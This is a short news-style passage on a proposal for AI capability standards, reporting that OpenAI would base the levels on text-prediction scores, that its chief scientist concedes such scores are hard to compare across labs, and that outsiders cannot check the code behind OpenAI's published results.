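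The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards. OpenAI wants to base the levels mainly on how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't check the internal code that produced them.
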